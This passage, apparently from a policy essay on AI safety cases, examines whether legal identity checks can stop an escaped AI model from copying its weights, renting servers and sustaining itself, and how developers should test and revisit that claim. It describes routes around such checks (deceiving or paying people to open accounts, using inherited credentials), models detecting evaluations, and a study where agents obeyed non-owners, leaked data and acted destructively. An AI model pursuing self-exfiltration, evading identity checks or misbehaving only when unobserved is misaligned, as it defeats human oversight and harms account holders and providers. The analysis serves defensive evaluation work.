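A developer who argues that a model is safe enough to release may reasonably cite identity checks if the claim is narrow. For example, the developer could defend the claim that an agent with no credentials and no human helper is unlikely to open enough legally verified accounts to keep the model running.

The claim doesn't cover an agent that inherits its owner's accounts or hires a freelancer. "Legally verified" excludes services such as GitHub, where an agent has already signed up as two different people. "Enough" allows for an occasional success with a careless seller, and the claim is limited to "this model" because a smaller one could run on a single cheap machine.

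Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether the model could copy its weights to an outside server and then pay for or steal more computing power. Anthropic thought the copy might well shut down because it ran out of money or hit a technical error, but counted this only as a "weak mitigating factor", which is about as much weight as this kind of argument deserves. It relied more on monitoring, the lack of evidence that the model had hidden goals, and the limited harm an escaped copy was likely to do.

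Anthropic based its point about money on the model's limited skill, not on its lack of a legal identity, so that point would get weaker as models improved. Anthropic also noted that criminals could steal the weights from the outside server, which might have weaker security than its own systems. That danger exists whether or not the copy can support itself, and an identity check that stopped the copy from renting a second server wouldn't prevent the theft.

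Developers should also avoid counting the same barrier twice. If an escaped model can't open an account or pay for a server because it has no bank account, those two problems are largely one obstacle. Multiplying the small probabilities of overcoming each, as if they were independent, would make the model look safer than it is.

### When to look at the claim again

Anthropic's February report included a table that other developers could copy. It listed the claims on which the safety argument depended, and gave an example of an event that would cast doubt on each one. For instance, the company claimed to know of no dangerous hidden goals in the model, and a new audit with major worrying findings would undermine that. A similar table for the identity barrier might look like this:

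| The developer assumes that | An event that should reopen the question |
|---|---|
| The agent has no usable credentials when it goes wrong | The developer connects it to email, payments or cloud accounts, or an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it |
| It can't pass a legally required identity check | An agent gets a verified account in a realistic test or a real incident |
| Nobody will pass the check for it | An agent pays or deceives someone into opening an account |
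| Sellers with enough computing power check who their customers are | A large seller stops checking, or the model becomes small enough to run on one ordinary rented machine |
| It can't cover its running costs | An agent pays for its own computing power for a month |

Some of these events happen without any change to the model, such as when a seller changes its sign-up form or a company connects an old agent to its payment system. A developer that reviews the argument only when it releases a new model would miss them. Stix and colleagues recommend a review at set intervals and whenever the level of risk changes. METR (2026) similarly considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release.

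It helps to decide in advance what counts as evidence. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from indications, which are documented cases of them. Unauthorized resource acquisition is one of its indicators. A documented case of an agent signing up with a second hosting company without its owner's knowledge would therefore be an indication, even if the bill came to only a few dollars.

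Developers sometimes revise their conclusions in this way. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Cost, realism and legal risk

Only tasks that involve an account need more than one condition, so testing under three conditions need not triple the testing time. This matters because evaluators often have only a few days with a new model. Apollo Research, for instance, had three with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a set has 20 tasks, four of them involve an account, and the evaluator runs each task ten times. Testing every task under one condition would take 200 runs, and testing every task under all three would take 600. Using all three conditions only for the four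 account tasks would bring the total to 280. If even that is too many, the evaluator can test under one condition and state which it was, which adds no runs.

Realism is a more serious problem. A simulated bank may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, and a colleague playing a freelancer already knows the client is an AI. The model may also detect that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed this awareness in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore didn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence about the model's alignment.

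This objection is weakest against the delegated condition. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that how much a test result should change estimates of risk depends partly on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use. Agents with access to somebody's email and cloud account are already common, and a tester can supply real accounts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and other researchers, describes a two-week study that did much of this. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, file systems and the ability to run commands in a live laboratory environment. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some with hostile intent. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't give reliable rates, but it shows that a small research group can run this kind of test.

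*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, calls for benchmarks that close the gap between how reliable agents appear in tests and how reliable they are in the real world. Giving agents in tests the same kinds of accounts that users give them would be an inexpensive first step.

Legal risk is the best reason for not running every test on the real internet. An agent that gives a bank a false name may be committing fraud on the tester's behalf, and a freelancer who opens an account for it could get into trouble too. Agents can also leave the test environment by accident. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists at least 11 cases that arose during evaluations, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.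 Such accidents could cost more if the agents had working payment cards.

Most of the useful tests don't require anyone to deceive a real company. A tester can open a cloud account honestly, tell the provider what it is for, set a low spending limit and see what the agent does with it. An informed volunteer can play the human helper and follow the agent's instructions up to the point where a real application would begin. Testers can also use black-market prices for verified accounts to roughly estimate what it would cost an agent to avoid the check, without buying one.

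Testing the identity check itself is harder to arrange. A bank could let an evaluator send agent-written applications through a copy of its system, much as companies hire security specialists to try to break into their networks. The bank would learn where its checks are weak, and the evaluator would get a success rate from a process close to the real one. Until banks agree to this, developers should label any figure for how often an agent gets past their checks as an estimate.
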